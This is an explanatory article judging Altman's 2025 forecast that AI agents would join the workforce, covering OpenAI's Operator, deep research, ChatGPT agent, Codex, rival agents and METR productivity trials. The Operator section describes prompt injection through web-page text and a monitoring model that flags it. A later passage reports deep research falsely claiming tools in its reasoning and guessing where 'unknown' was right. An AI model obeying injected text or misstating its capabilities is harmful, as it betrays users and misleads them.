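# Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

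## What Altman predicted and how it can be tested

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicted that AI agents might enter the workforce that year and change what companies produce. AI agents are programs that carry out work for a person instead of only answering questions. A year later, commentators disagreed about whether the prediction had come true, partly because they had interpreted it differently.

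The prediction is one sentence in "Reflections", a post on Altman's personal blog for ChatGPT's second birthday. Most of the post looks back on ChatGPT's growth from about 100 million to more than 300 million weekly users and on the board's decision to fire him in November 2023. The blog's feed lists the post at 01:37 UTC on 6 January, which was late afternoon on 5 January in California, so VentureBeat (2025) dates it to the 5th and NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) to the 6th.

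Altman wrote, "We believe that, in 2025, we may see the first AI agents ..." Just before this, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. These are separate claims, and only the one about agents has a date.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. A person sets the goal. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, a click or a command, and the software around the model carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose its next action, and the loop continues until the model judges the task complete or reaches a preset limit. A coding agent, for example, edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error message and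 edits again. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, separates agents from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. It also warns that autonomy costs more and lets errors compound.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, settled on nearly the same definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). He had collected 211 definitions from his readers, and he blamed OpenAI for much of the confusion. He reported that Altman's favourite definition is "AI systems that can do work for you independently", which leaves out how the system works and how much it can do. He also wrote that business people often mean a replacement for a human employee. "Join the workforce" is closer to that meaning, which is much harder to meet than a model with tools in a loop.

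### The sentence, part by part

"We believe" presents the forecast as OpenAI's view and not only Altman's, but gives no probability. "May see" means only that the outcome is possible, which someone could say while thinking it unlikely.

The word "first" makes the prediction much easier to meet, because a handful of agents would be enough. Arguably, some were already at work. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had launched its Agentforce product in September 2024 and was using it to answer support inquiries. If that counts as joining the workforce, the first half of the prediction was true before Altman published it. A test that excludes Agentforce would have to specify what a system must do beyond answering support inquiries.

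Altman put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, which suggests a figure of speech, but he did not say what he meant by it. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport takes the phrase almost literally in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* He describes a world in which a manager assigns projects to an agent as she would to an employee, and he judges that the forecast failed by that standard. Under a looser interpretation, people only need to hand over pieces of work to agents. Some reporters disliked the metaphor from the start. Axios' *AI+* newsletter (2025), written from the World Economic Forum in Davos, warned that an agent which performs tasks "is not your coworker".

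Altman did not say how large a change would have to be to count as "materially change." In company accounts, a change is material if it is large enough to affect an investor's decision, but nothing in the post suggests that he meant this.

"Output of companies" could mean how much they make, how good it is, or what kind of thing they make. It does not obviously include doing the same work with fewer people, since that lowers costs without changing output. Because "companies" is plural, the change must occur at two or more. AI companies that use their own agents would presumably count, which makes the prediction easier to satisfy and less interesting.

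Altman joined two claims with an "and", that agents would start doing companies' work and that they would change what those companies produce. Both have to hold for the prediction to be true, so evidence of adoption alone can settle only the first claim. The chance of both is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. A forecaster who is 80% sure that agents will be at work, and who sees a 50% chance of a material effect if they are, should give the whole prediction a 40% chance.

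### Three readings

Altman didn't specify a measure, so anyone who wants to test his prediction has to choose one. Three versions of the prediction cover most of what people have taken him to mean. In the table, a pilot is a limited trial in a company, and scaled use means the tool is part of regular work.

| Reading | The prediction holds if | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Agents did delegated work in some companies and changed those companies' output | Identifiable companies with agents in regular use and a measured change in what they shipped, sold or resolved | Agents that never left the pilot stage, or whose work staff had to redo |
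| Middle | This happened in several kinds of office work and in a sizeable share of companies | Surveys that find scaled use in several departments, with changes in output outside software as well | Scaled use in few companies, or changes in output confined to one occupation |
| Strong | The change shows in broad surveys of firms or in national statistics | Firms across the economy that report higher output because of agents, or a rise in productivity that economists can trace to them | Broad surveys in which most firms report no effect, or statistics with no change that agents explain |

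The deadline for all three is 31 December 2025. A survey published in 2026 is good evidence if it describes 2025, but a company that got its agents working in March 2026 does not support the forecast.

The readings also differ in how easy they are to settle. The weak one is very hard to refute, because a few good cases anywhere would be enough to support it. Sellers' testimonials should not count as such cases unless they are backed by a comparison with what the company produced before, or would have produced without agents. The strong reading is hard to confirm, since official statistics arrive late and rarely isolate one technology, but it would count heavily against this reading if broad surveys found no effect. The middle reading keeps some of Altman's vagueness because it uses the word "sizeable". One company in a hundred would clearly be too few and one in three would clearly be enough,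 but people could disagree about shares in between.

### What "may" is worth

Defining the event does not settle how probable Altman considered it. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the probability they gave and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong result scores 1.

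If "may" means 30%, the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 when the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 when it does not (lower is better). If "may" means 80%, the scores are 0.04 and 0.64. So if agents changed nothing that year, Altman's forecast would look either quite good or about seven times worse, depending on a probability he never gave. A defender can pick 80% after a success and 30% after a failure, and a critic can do the reverse.

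Research on how people understand words like "may" does not make the forecast easier to test. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several older studies of human readers and puts "may" at 49.5%, though on a count of only 27, compared with 2,663 for "possible" at 46.4%. A forecast of 49.5% gets a Brier score of about 0.25 whether or not it comes true, the same as answering "fifty-fifty" to every question. The averages also hide disagreement between readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that "possible" has the widest spread of any common probability expression, with some people placing it near zero and others near 50%.

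The opening words, "we believe", express more confidence than "may", but they don't imply a particular probability for the event. In a survey that *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces, the median reader took "we believe" to mean 75%. Altman believed that something *may* happen, so the 75% would be his confidence that the event is possible.

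Even if Altman had given a probability of 80%, the outcome in 2025 could not have refuted it, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Only many forecasts could show that the events a forecaster rates at 80% happen just half the time. Still, a probability would have let readers score his prediction, and score it badly if it failed, which they can't do with "may".

### How others made the claim firmer

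Many readers never saw the "may" in Altman's prediction. NDTV quoted it under a photograph but opened its report by saying that agents "will" join the workforce. VentureBeat printed the full sentence, but under a subheading that omitted the word. The OECD's *OpenAI’s AI Workforce and Superintelligence Drive Spark Hazard Warnings* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, also omitted it.

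TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) distorted the prediction more seriously by merging the dated claim about agents with the undated claim about AGI in the neighbouring sentence. It also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. VentureBeat pointed out that the post gave no timeline for AGI. In a Bloomberg interview published the same day, Altman had said that AGI would "probably" arrive during the coming presidential term, which runs to January 2029. Rumours that OpenAI already had AGI spread anyway, and Fortune (2025) reported that by 20 January he was telling fans to lower their expectations.

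At Davos on 21 January, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, called 2025 the year in which ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". His examples, in Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he added: "We're going to be able to do that, no question." Two days later OpenAI released Operator, an agent for such tasks on the web. Weil's forecast is much easier to test than Altman's because it names tasks and "no question" implies a probability close to 100%, which would give a Brier score close to 1 if he were wrong. His claim is also smaller than Altman's, because a chatbot can book a table without changing any company's output.

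Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said on 22 January that today's chief executives are probably the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings", according to Axios' *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* (2025). He called agents "digital labor", put the market for it in the trillions of dollars and, as Newport recalls, spoke of a "digital labor revolution". Benioff sounded surer than Altman, but his prediction about chief executives is harder to test because it has no date and a single agent per company might satisfy it. As evidence, he said Agentforce was so productive that Salesforce's human support staff had less to do and might move to sales. That is the kind of effect Altman was predicting, but Benioff was describing a product his company sells. Companies with less at stake were more subdued. Many had launched AI pilots but found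 it hard to get companywide value from them, according to Axios' *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value* (2025).

### Two sceptical forecasts

At the start of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published 25 predictions for the year in *Review of past predictions*, sorted by confidence. He predicted with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped" all year but remain "far from reliable", except possibly in "very narrow use cases". Stating his confidence improves on Altman's "may", but the prediction itself is hardly more testable than Altman's, because Marcus did not say how often an agent must succeed to be reliable, and a critic could count a success as large as coding as a "very narrow" use case. By his own later count, sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions were correct.

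Other items on the list are easier to check. Marcus predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The 10% threshold is so high that the first prediction could hold even if the strong reading of Altman's sentence came true. Marcus had only medium confidence in the prediction most relevant to Altman's, that companies would keep experimenting and adoption in scaled-up production systems would stay "tentative". If that held, the middle reading would be hard to defend, but the weak one could still be true, so Marcus and Altman could both be right on some interpretations.

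Willison made his prediction easier to test by defining the kind of agent he meant. On a podcast recorded on 6 January, and in a post a few days later, he predicted that agents would "fail to happen, again", meaning assistants that go out into the world and act semi-autonomously on a person's behalf, for instance by booking flights. His reason was that language models are gullible, and one with a credit card might buy from the first website that claims to have a bargain. He exempted coding and research assistants because they already worked, a distinction Altman's sentence does not make. Looking back on 31 December in *2025: The year in LLMs*, Willison (2025) called himself half right, because the do-anything assistant had not appeared but agents for code and search had become extraordinarily useful.

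### Altman's restatements

Altman returned to the subject on 9 February in a post called "Three Observations". He wrote that OpenAI was "now starting to roll out AI agents", which would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". By writing "eventually", he dropped the deadline from the most ambitious part of the January claim. He asked readers to imagine a software agent that could one day do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need plenty of human supervision and have some surprising weaknesses. He then asked them to imagine a million of these agents, in every field of knowledge work. He expected people to spend their time in 2025 mostly as they had in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the strong reading, although agents could in principle raise output without changing anyone's day very much.

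By 10 June, Altman wrote as if the forecast had come true. "2025 has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work," he said in "The Gentle Singularity", adding that computer programming would never be the same. He then wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that produce novel insights and that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world. He apparently ranks "may" below "likely", and the median reader in the survey above took "likely" to mean 70%. So 80% is probably too high for the "may" in his January sentence, and 30% to 50% seems a fairer guess.

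In the June post, Altman claims success for the first half of the prediction, and in one occupation. He says AI can greatly amplify the output of the people who use it, but does not claim that agents had changed the output of companies.

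## OpenAI's general-purpose agents: Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had released two agents by the time Altman wrote in February 2025 that it was "now starting to roll out AI agents". Operator used websites on a person's behalf, and deep research searched the web and wrote reports. In July OpenAI merged them into a third product, ChatGPT agent. With these products, OpenAI was trying to build a general-purpose agent, one that could do any computer task, usually through a web browser. They were obvious candidates to join the workforce outside software in 2025.

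### Operator

Operator came out on 23 January as a "research preview", an early version meant to gather feedback. Only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use it. The subscription cost $200 a month, according to *Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the underlying model, which combines GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). At each step, the software adds a new screenshot of the browser to the model's context. The model reasons in writing about what to do next, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then clicks, scrolls or types. Because it works from the pixels on the screen, websites don't have to provide a special interface for it.

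Operator hands the browser back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it should also ask for approval before it submits an order or sends an email, and users have to supervise it closely on email and financial sites. It declines banking transactions and decisions about job applications. These rules are sensible for a program that can spend money, but they require a person to stay nearby, which makes Operator less like an employee.

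Some of the caution was a response to prompt injection, in which text on a web page gives the model instructions the user never intended. OpenAI said its model had recognised all but one such attack in an early round of internal testing, but Willison expected new attacks to succeed once outsiders started trying. He advised users to start a fresh session for each task so that Operator would not have access to their old logins. A second model monitored the screen for suspicious text and sometimes flagged harmless text. Miles Brundage shared a screenshot in which it had paused a task because of the user's own meme caption, "I can assist with any user request".

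At its launch in January 2025, the model succeeded on 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that covers whole operating systems. The previous best was 22.0%, and people manage 72.4%. It scored 58.1% on WebArena, which uses offline imitations of shops, forums and similar sites, against 78.2% for people. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites and mostly simple tasks, it scored 87%. Agents designed only for the web had already reached 57.1% on WebArena and 87% on WebVoyager, so the main advance was that one model could do all of this with just a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. The technology has since advanced. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent, launched in July 2026, that clicks and types across a person's desktop programs in the background.

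OpenAI also published a few trials of Operator on everyday tasks. It chose them to illustrate known strengths and weaknesses, so they do not show how often Operator succeeded overall.

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Enter a seven-item shopping list in the to-do app Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a deal on a soda and check whether it is gluten-free | 9 |
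| Find a London concert hall to hire, with hints about the website | 8 |
| Find the same concert hall without the hints | 3 |
| Enter and format text in an unfamiliar web editor | 4 |
| Find an energy-efficient townhouse in Seattle within a budget | 3 |

The two concert-hall prompts asked for the same thing, but the first gave an end time for the booking and told Operator to check the site's filters. Ten attempts at each prompt are too few to show how much these hints helped. If they made no difference, a gap as large as 8 successes to 3 would still appear about 7% of the time.

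An independent trial supports the same conclusion, though. OpenAI gave early access to Every, an AI newsletter, whose writers asked Operator how Spotify Wrapped, the music service's annual summary for listeners, had changed over the years. Operator failed at first because it could not filter search results by year, but it succeeded once they told it to use Google's advanced search tools. Every's *We Tried OpenAI’s New Agent* (2025) was enthusiastic about the result, because Operator had worked for more than 20 minutes with only a little prompting, while agents six months earlier often went wrong within seconds. The writers also thought it could handle chores that take a person 15 to 20 minutes of clicking.

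They were less impressed by its reading. Operator found *War and Peace* online and read the first chapter, but they found its summary bland and thought OpenAI's o1 model would have written a better one. Many websites, including Reddit, blocked AI agents, and OpenAI kept Operator off YouTube and the design tool Figma. These restrictions would have limited its use in an office even if the model had made no mistakes.

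### Deep research

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February, again to Pro subscribers first. The agent spends 5 to 30 minutes on a user's question. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes how the agent plans a search, opens web pages and PDFs, and changes course when it finds something unexpected or reaches a dead end. It can run Python code to analyse data and draw graphs. It then writes a report that cites specific passages in its sources.

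The model learned to do this through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, some with a known answer and others open-ended with a marking scheme. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), another model graded the responses during training. Grading is easier for research than for many kinds of office work, where nobody has written down what a good result looks like.

Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. OpenAI's o1 had scored 9.1% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 9.4%. Deep research had some advantage in this comparison because it could browse the web and run code during the test. The exam consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so it does not measure whether a long report is accurate or useful.

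Much of the early praise for deep research came from people with a stake in it. *We're in Deep Research* quotes a post in which Altman wrote that he had spent hours looking for an old NSX, a Honda sports car, before the tool "just… found it". OpenAI said experts judged that the tool had automated hours of difficult work, including four hours on a chemistry question about how polymers absorb mixed gases. *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Frank Downing of ARK Invest, an investment firm whose venture fund had put money into OpenAI, found the tool's research and analysis deeper than those of a competing Google product.

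Outside testers found that deep research sometimes claimed in its written reasoning to have tools it did not have. In OpenAI's own test for social stereotypes, it answered 95% of the clear questions correctly but only 63% of the ambiguous ones, where the right answer was "unknown". It chose that answer much less often than some other models. The test did not cover its research reports, but guessing would be a serious fault in a research assistant, since a client may not notice when a guess has filled a gap in the evidence.

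OpenAI also tested deep research on a separate set of questions about people and found that it made up facts less often than earlier models. The measured error rate was somewhat too high because some correct answers didn't match the test's outdated answer key. For example, the model might correctly list more of a celebrity's children than the key did.

At a business forum in Tokyo, Altman said deep research could do "a single-digit percentage" of the world's economically valuable tasks. He called this an estimate, according to Dawn's *OpenAI announces new ‘deep research’ tool for ChatGPT*, and on X he called it a "very approximate vibe". Every's *Does OpenAI’s Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025) calculated that, if every task were a job, 5% would equal 8.2 million American workers. By the same calculation, 1% would be 1.6 million and 9% almost 15 million. But a job is made up of many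 tasks, and deep research does only one kind, so it could replace far fewer workers.

A better check is to multiply the share of valuable tasks that consist of online research by the share of those that deep research does well. OpenAI charted deep research's pass rate on expert-level tasks in an internal evaluation, using a scale that stops at 20%. At a 20% pass rate, online research would have to make up 5% of all valuable tasks, including farming, nursing and building, for deep research to do even 1% of them. Ordinary research is easier than OpenAI's expert tasks, so the required share is probably lower. Still, Altman's estimate seems too high unless "can do" includes drafts that a person has to correct.

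Newer models did much better on professional work. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that GPT-5-level systems matched or beat professionals on about half the tasks in GDPval, its test of work such as legal briefs and market research. This result is not evidence for the February estimate, which concerned an older system and every task in the economy.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July, was meant to combine Operator's ability to act on websites with deep research's skill at analysis. Operator was poor at analysis, and deep research could only read and write. ChatGPT agent had its own virtual computer, with a text browser for reading long documents, a visual browser for clicking through websites, and a terminal for running commands. It could download a file, edit it with a command and view the result in the browser. Users could also connect accounts such as Gmail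 and GitHub, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*.

ChatGPT agent was available to far more people at launch than Operator had been. Pro, Plus and Team subscribers got it immediately, and Enterprise and Edu subscribers got it on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025). But Plus and Team users could make only 40 requests a month, or about two per working day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reported. Pro users got 400, and OpenAI sold extra requests. At large companies, the agent was off by default, so an administrator had to turn it on first. These limits make it hard to believe that ChatGPT agent could have changed the output of many companies by December, however well it worked.

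About a year after Altman's prediction, Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi of The Information judged that he had been "overly optimistic". A person with knowledge of the project told them that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch. That was about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly. A few months later, the agent had fewer than one million. Over the same period, OpenAI halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

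The Information also reported that the product missed an internal goal of reaching 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If this meant all 680 million weekly users, the goal was 68 million people. OpenAI could not have reached that with a product for subscribers only, because subscribers made up just 5% of weekly users. If the goal referred to paying users, ChatGPT agent met it at the peak and then fell to less than 3%. The fall in use is therefore much stronger evidence of failure than the missed goal. All these figures depend on anonymous sources, but the reported drop of at least 75% is so large that use would still have fallen sharply even if the figures were somewhat wrong.

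On 1 December, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. Newsday reported that the delayed agents were for health and shopping, and that the priorities were the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalisation. Altman therefore put agents behind the chatbot in the last month of the year in which he had predicted they would join the workforce. He may have done this because he was worried about losing chatbot users after Google released its Gemini 3 model in November, and not because he had given up on agents.

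OpenAI replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, an agent it launched on 9 July 2026 and built with technology from its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but got stuck at the login because it couldn't hand the browser over to the user. On 25 August, OpenAI added support for some websites that require a login, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

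### Why people stopped using it

The Information's source said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* added that some subscribers did not know the agent existed and that its name was confusing, since ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code without it. If this confusion was the main problem, OpenAI had a capable product but explained it badly.

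Newport, Marcus and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the agents were not good enough. Newport described ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. This is only one anecdote, but house-hunting was also among the tasks on which Operator had done worst in OpenAI's own trials. Newport concluded that nobody had built agents for other kinds of work that were as successful as coding agents.

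With five months of 2025 left, Marcus (2025) argued in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* that agents were failing because language models imitate the words people use while completing a task, without understanding what it means to delete a database or invent a calendar entry. He added that tasks with many steps give errors more chances to occur. If each step works 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only 8% of the time.

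This arithmetic is too pessimistic for an agent that can correct its mistakes. OpenAI found that its computer-use model did better on OSWorld when it was allowed more steps, presumably in part because it could recover from errors. But some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, can't be undone. Marcus also cited a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark on which agents failed up to 70% of some tasks, and a bookkeeping test in which errors accumulated over a year's worth of accounts. The bookkeeping test predated ChatGPT agent, but Marcus doubted that the new product would have done much better.

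Karpathy was less pessimistic about agents than Newport suggests. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this would be "the decade of agents", not the year of agents. He said agents lacked intelligence, could not use computers well enough and did not remember what people told them. Newport says Karpathy "implicitly agreed" with Marcus, who thinks language models will never be able to do what the companies promised. But Karpathy called the remaining problems "tractable" and said he used coding agents every day. In his early years at OpenAI, he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He thought the project failed because it came before language models, which he now considers a necessary foundation.

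Karpathy also held agents to a high standard. Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog post about the interview, that Karpathy was thinking of an agent as something like an employee or intern. An agent could fall well short of that and still do useful work for a company.

The fall in use fits the capability explanation better. Someone who has never heard of a product, or can't imagine a use for it, probably won't try it, but four million subscribers used ChatGPT agent in a single week and most of them later stopped using it. Some were surely just curious, but others seem to have had a task in mind and been disappointed. A reader of Marcus's newsletter tried the agent on his own job and got a mangled report with outdated information and wrong citations.

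Unreliability would have driven people away even when the agent sometimes succeeded. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and writing the request and checking the result take c minutes. If the user redoes every failure by hand, the agent saves pT − c minutes on average. For a 20-minute task with 5 minutes of prompting and checking, the average saving is 15 minutes at Operator's success rate on the shopping list, but only one minute at its success rate on the house search. ChatGPT agent came later and may have succeeded more often, but the same formula applies to it.

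Confusion about the product's purpose probably contributed, and unreliability would have made the confusion worse, because it is hard to learn what an agent is for when it handles one website perfectly and gets stuck on the next. The Decoder lists speed, reliability and security among the causes of the decline. It also reports that OpenAI turned to specialised agents, such as one for shopping research, partly because a tool with fewer features is easier to make reliable.

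Marcus's stronger claim, that language models will probably never provide the basis for reliable agents, has held up less well. ChatGPT Work runs on a language model, GPT-5.6, and can work on a project for hours. It makes slideshows, which OpenAI had named as a weakness of Operator, and it operates desktop programs, nine months after Karpathy said that agents "can't do computer use". This does not yet show that such an agent could replace Karpathy's intern, who would also learn on the job. ChatGPT Work also came six months too late for Altman's forecast.

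## Codex and the rival agents

Use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was growing fast in the autumn of 2025, while subscribers were abandoning ChatGPT agent. Altman's prediction is most likely to be true in software, which is also where researchers have tested most carefully whether AI tools change how much people produce.

### Codex in 2025

OpenAI took the name Codex from an older family of code-writing models that it had retired in 2023. The new Codex began on 16 April 2025 as Codex CLI, an open-source agent that runs on the developer's own machine and takes typed commands, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2025). On 16 May OpenAI added a version that runs in the cloud, so a developer could hand over a task and do something else in the meantime.

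OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes how Codex works. The developer types a request, such as a bug to fix. Codex opens an isolated workspace containing a copy of the repository, the project's code and its history. It reads and edits files, runs the project's tests and tries again if they fail. This takes 1 to 30 minutes, and Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, put the typical wait at eight to ten. Codex then saves its changes and cites the test results and command logs so that the developer can trace what it did. The developer can ask for revisions or open a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the shared code.

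At launch, Codex could not use the internet during a task, and developers could not correct it midway. OpenAI told users to check all of the code it produced themselves. The company's own engineers mostly gave it repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests. At Superhuman, an early tester, product managers used Codex to make small code changes and needed an engineer only for the review. These tasks were clearly delegated work, though closer to what a manager would give a new intern than to a whole project.

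In September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model built for its Codex agent (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025), and it made Codex generally available on 6 October. By then daily use had grown more than tenfold since early August, according to OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025). The company said that nearly all its engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July, and that they merged 70% more pull requests each week. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said 92% of its technical staff used Codex daily.

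If the true figure is even half the 70% OpenAI reported, agents materially changed the output of at least one company in 2025. But OpenAI was describing its own product and did not explain what it was comparing. Engineers who used Codex may have already been more productive than their colleagues, or they may have split their work into smaller pull requests. OpenAI also said Codex had cut the time Cisco, a customer, spent reviewing complex pull requests "by up to 50%", but this is weaker evidence because it describes only the best case.

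### Why software came first

Operator had to use a picture of the screen to work out where to click. A coding agent can do most of its work by typing commands and reading the output, which suits a model trained on text. A failed command often produces an error message that includes the reason, but a drop-down menu that won't open usually produces no message. Karpathy said in his October interview with Patel that code has always been text and that programmers already have tools that display exactly what changed, but that nothing comparable exists for slides.

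Tests also help coding agents. OpenAI trained the first Codex model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and taught it to run tests repeatedly until they passed. Tests provide an easily computed reward in training, and later let the agent catch mistakes before anyone else sees them. If an agent gets a task right 70% of the time, its attempts are independent, and the tests detect every failure, it will succeed within three tries about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The true gain is smaller, because real tests miss some errors and an agent that misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again. Still, an agent booking a hotel or writing a market report has no such test to run.

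Mistakes also do less harm in software, because Codex works on a copy of the code and a bad change has little effect until someone merges it. Software teams had a routine for checking each other's work long before they had agents.

Newport recalls that it seemed natural to expect the skill of coding agents to carry over to other work. He dates the success of Claude Code and Codex to "previous years", but Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released the Codex agent two months later. Much of what Newport treats as the background to Altman's forecast therefore happened in 2025, the year the forecast covered.

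### The rivals and their revenue

By the end of 2025, customers were spending heavily on competing agents. The table gives the annualised revenue that the companies announced, which is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

| Agent and maker | What it did | Who paid | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Edited and tested code from the command line | Developers and companies | $1 billion in November 2025 |
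| Cursor (Anysphere) | Code editor with a built-in agent | Developers and companies | Over $1 billion in November 2025, for the whole editor |
| GitHub's coding agent (Microsoft) | Took an assigned task and opened a pull request | Subscribers to paid Copilot plans | None announced separately |
| Devin (Cognition) | Worked on software tasks in the cloud | Mainly companies' engineering teams | $73 million in June 2025 |
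| Agentforce (Salesforce) | Answered customers' questions and handled routine requests | Companies that use Salesforce | About $540 million in October 2025 |
| Manus (Butterfly Effect) | Research, slides, websites and other computer tasks | Mostly individual subscribers | Over $100 million in December 2025 |

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a count of users, since people tend to cancel tools that don't help them, but it doesn't show that the buyers produced more. Cursor's revenue also includes payments from customers who mainly wanted its autocomplete. Manus had found paying customers for a general-purpose agent, but its revenue was small compared with the $1.4 billion that OpenAI still expected from agents in 2025.

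Agentforce is the main example outside software. In a podcast interview released around the start of September, Benioff said Salesforce had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. The company later said that Agentforce had reduced the number of cases its staff handled, that it no longer needed to fill every support vacancy, and that it had moved hundreds of people into areas such as sales. Since the total reduction was about 4,000, most of it must have come from something other than these transfers.

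If customers got the same help from 5,000 people as from 9,000, each remaining employee supported 1.8 times as many customers. That would be a large effect, but it would fit Altman's wording only if the service improved or the transferred staff sold more. Benioff also gave no comparison to separate the effect of the agents from other reasons for cutting jobs.

### Were developers faster?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, longer code or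 more pull requests could not inflate the result. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the change in completion time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The developers expected −24% beforehand and estimated −20% afterwards. The measured result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. Developers' own reports of how much time AI saves them are therefore poor evidence.

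The trial is weaker evidence about Altman's forecast than many people assumed. The developers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, which left AI less room to help, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. They mostly worked alongside a tool instead of delegating whole tasks to it. The trial ran from February to June, and the cloud version of Codex had barely appeared by the time it ended. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not mean AI is useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one.

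METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated a change in task time of −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance. Developers who ran agents in the background while doing something else found it hard to report how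 long a task had taken. METR concludes that the tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, but it can't say by how much.

Speed doesn't fully measure output, because AI can also change which tasks people take on. In early 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about the value of what they produced rather than how fast they worked. A researcher might now build an interactive dashboard that would previously have taken too long, which adds to their output even if none of their old tasks got faster.

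### From more code to more software

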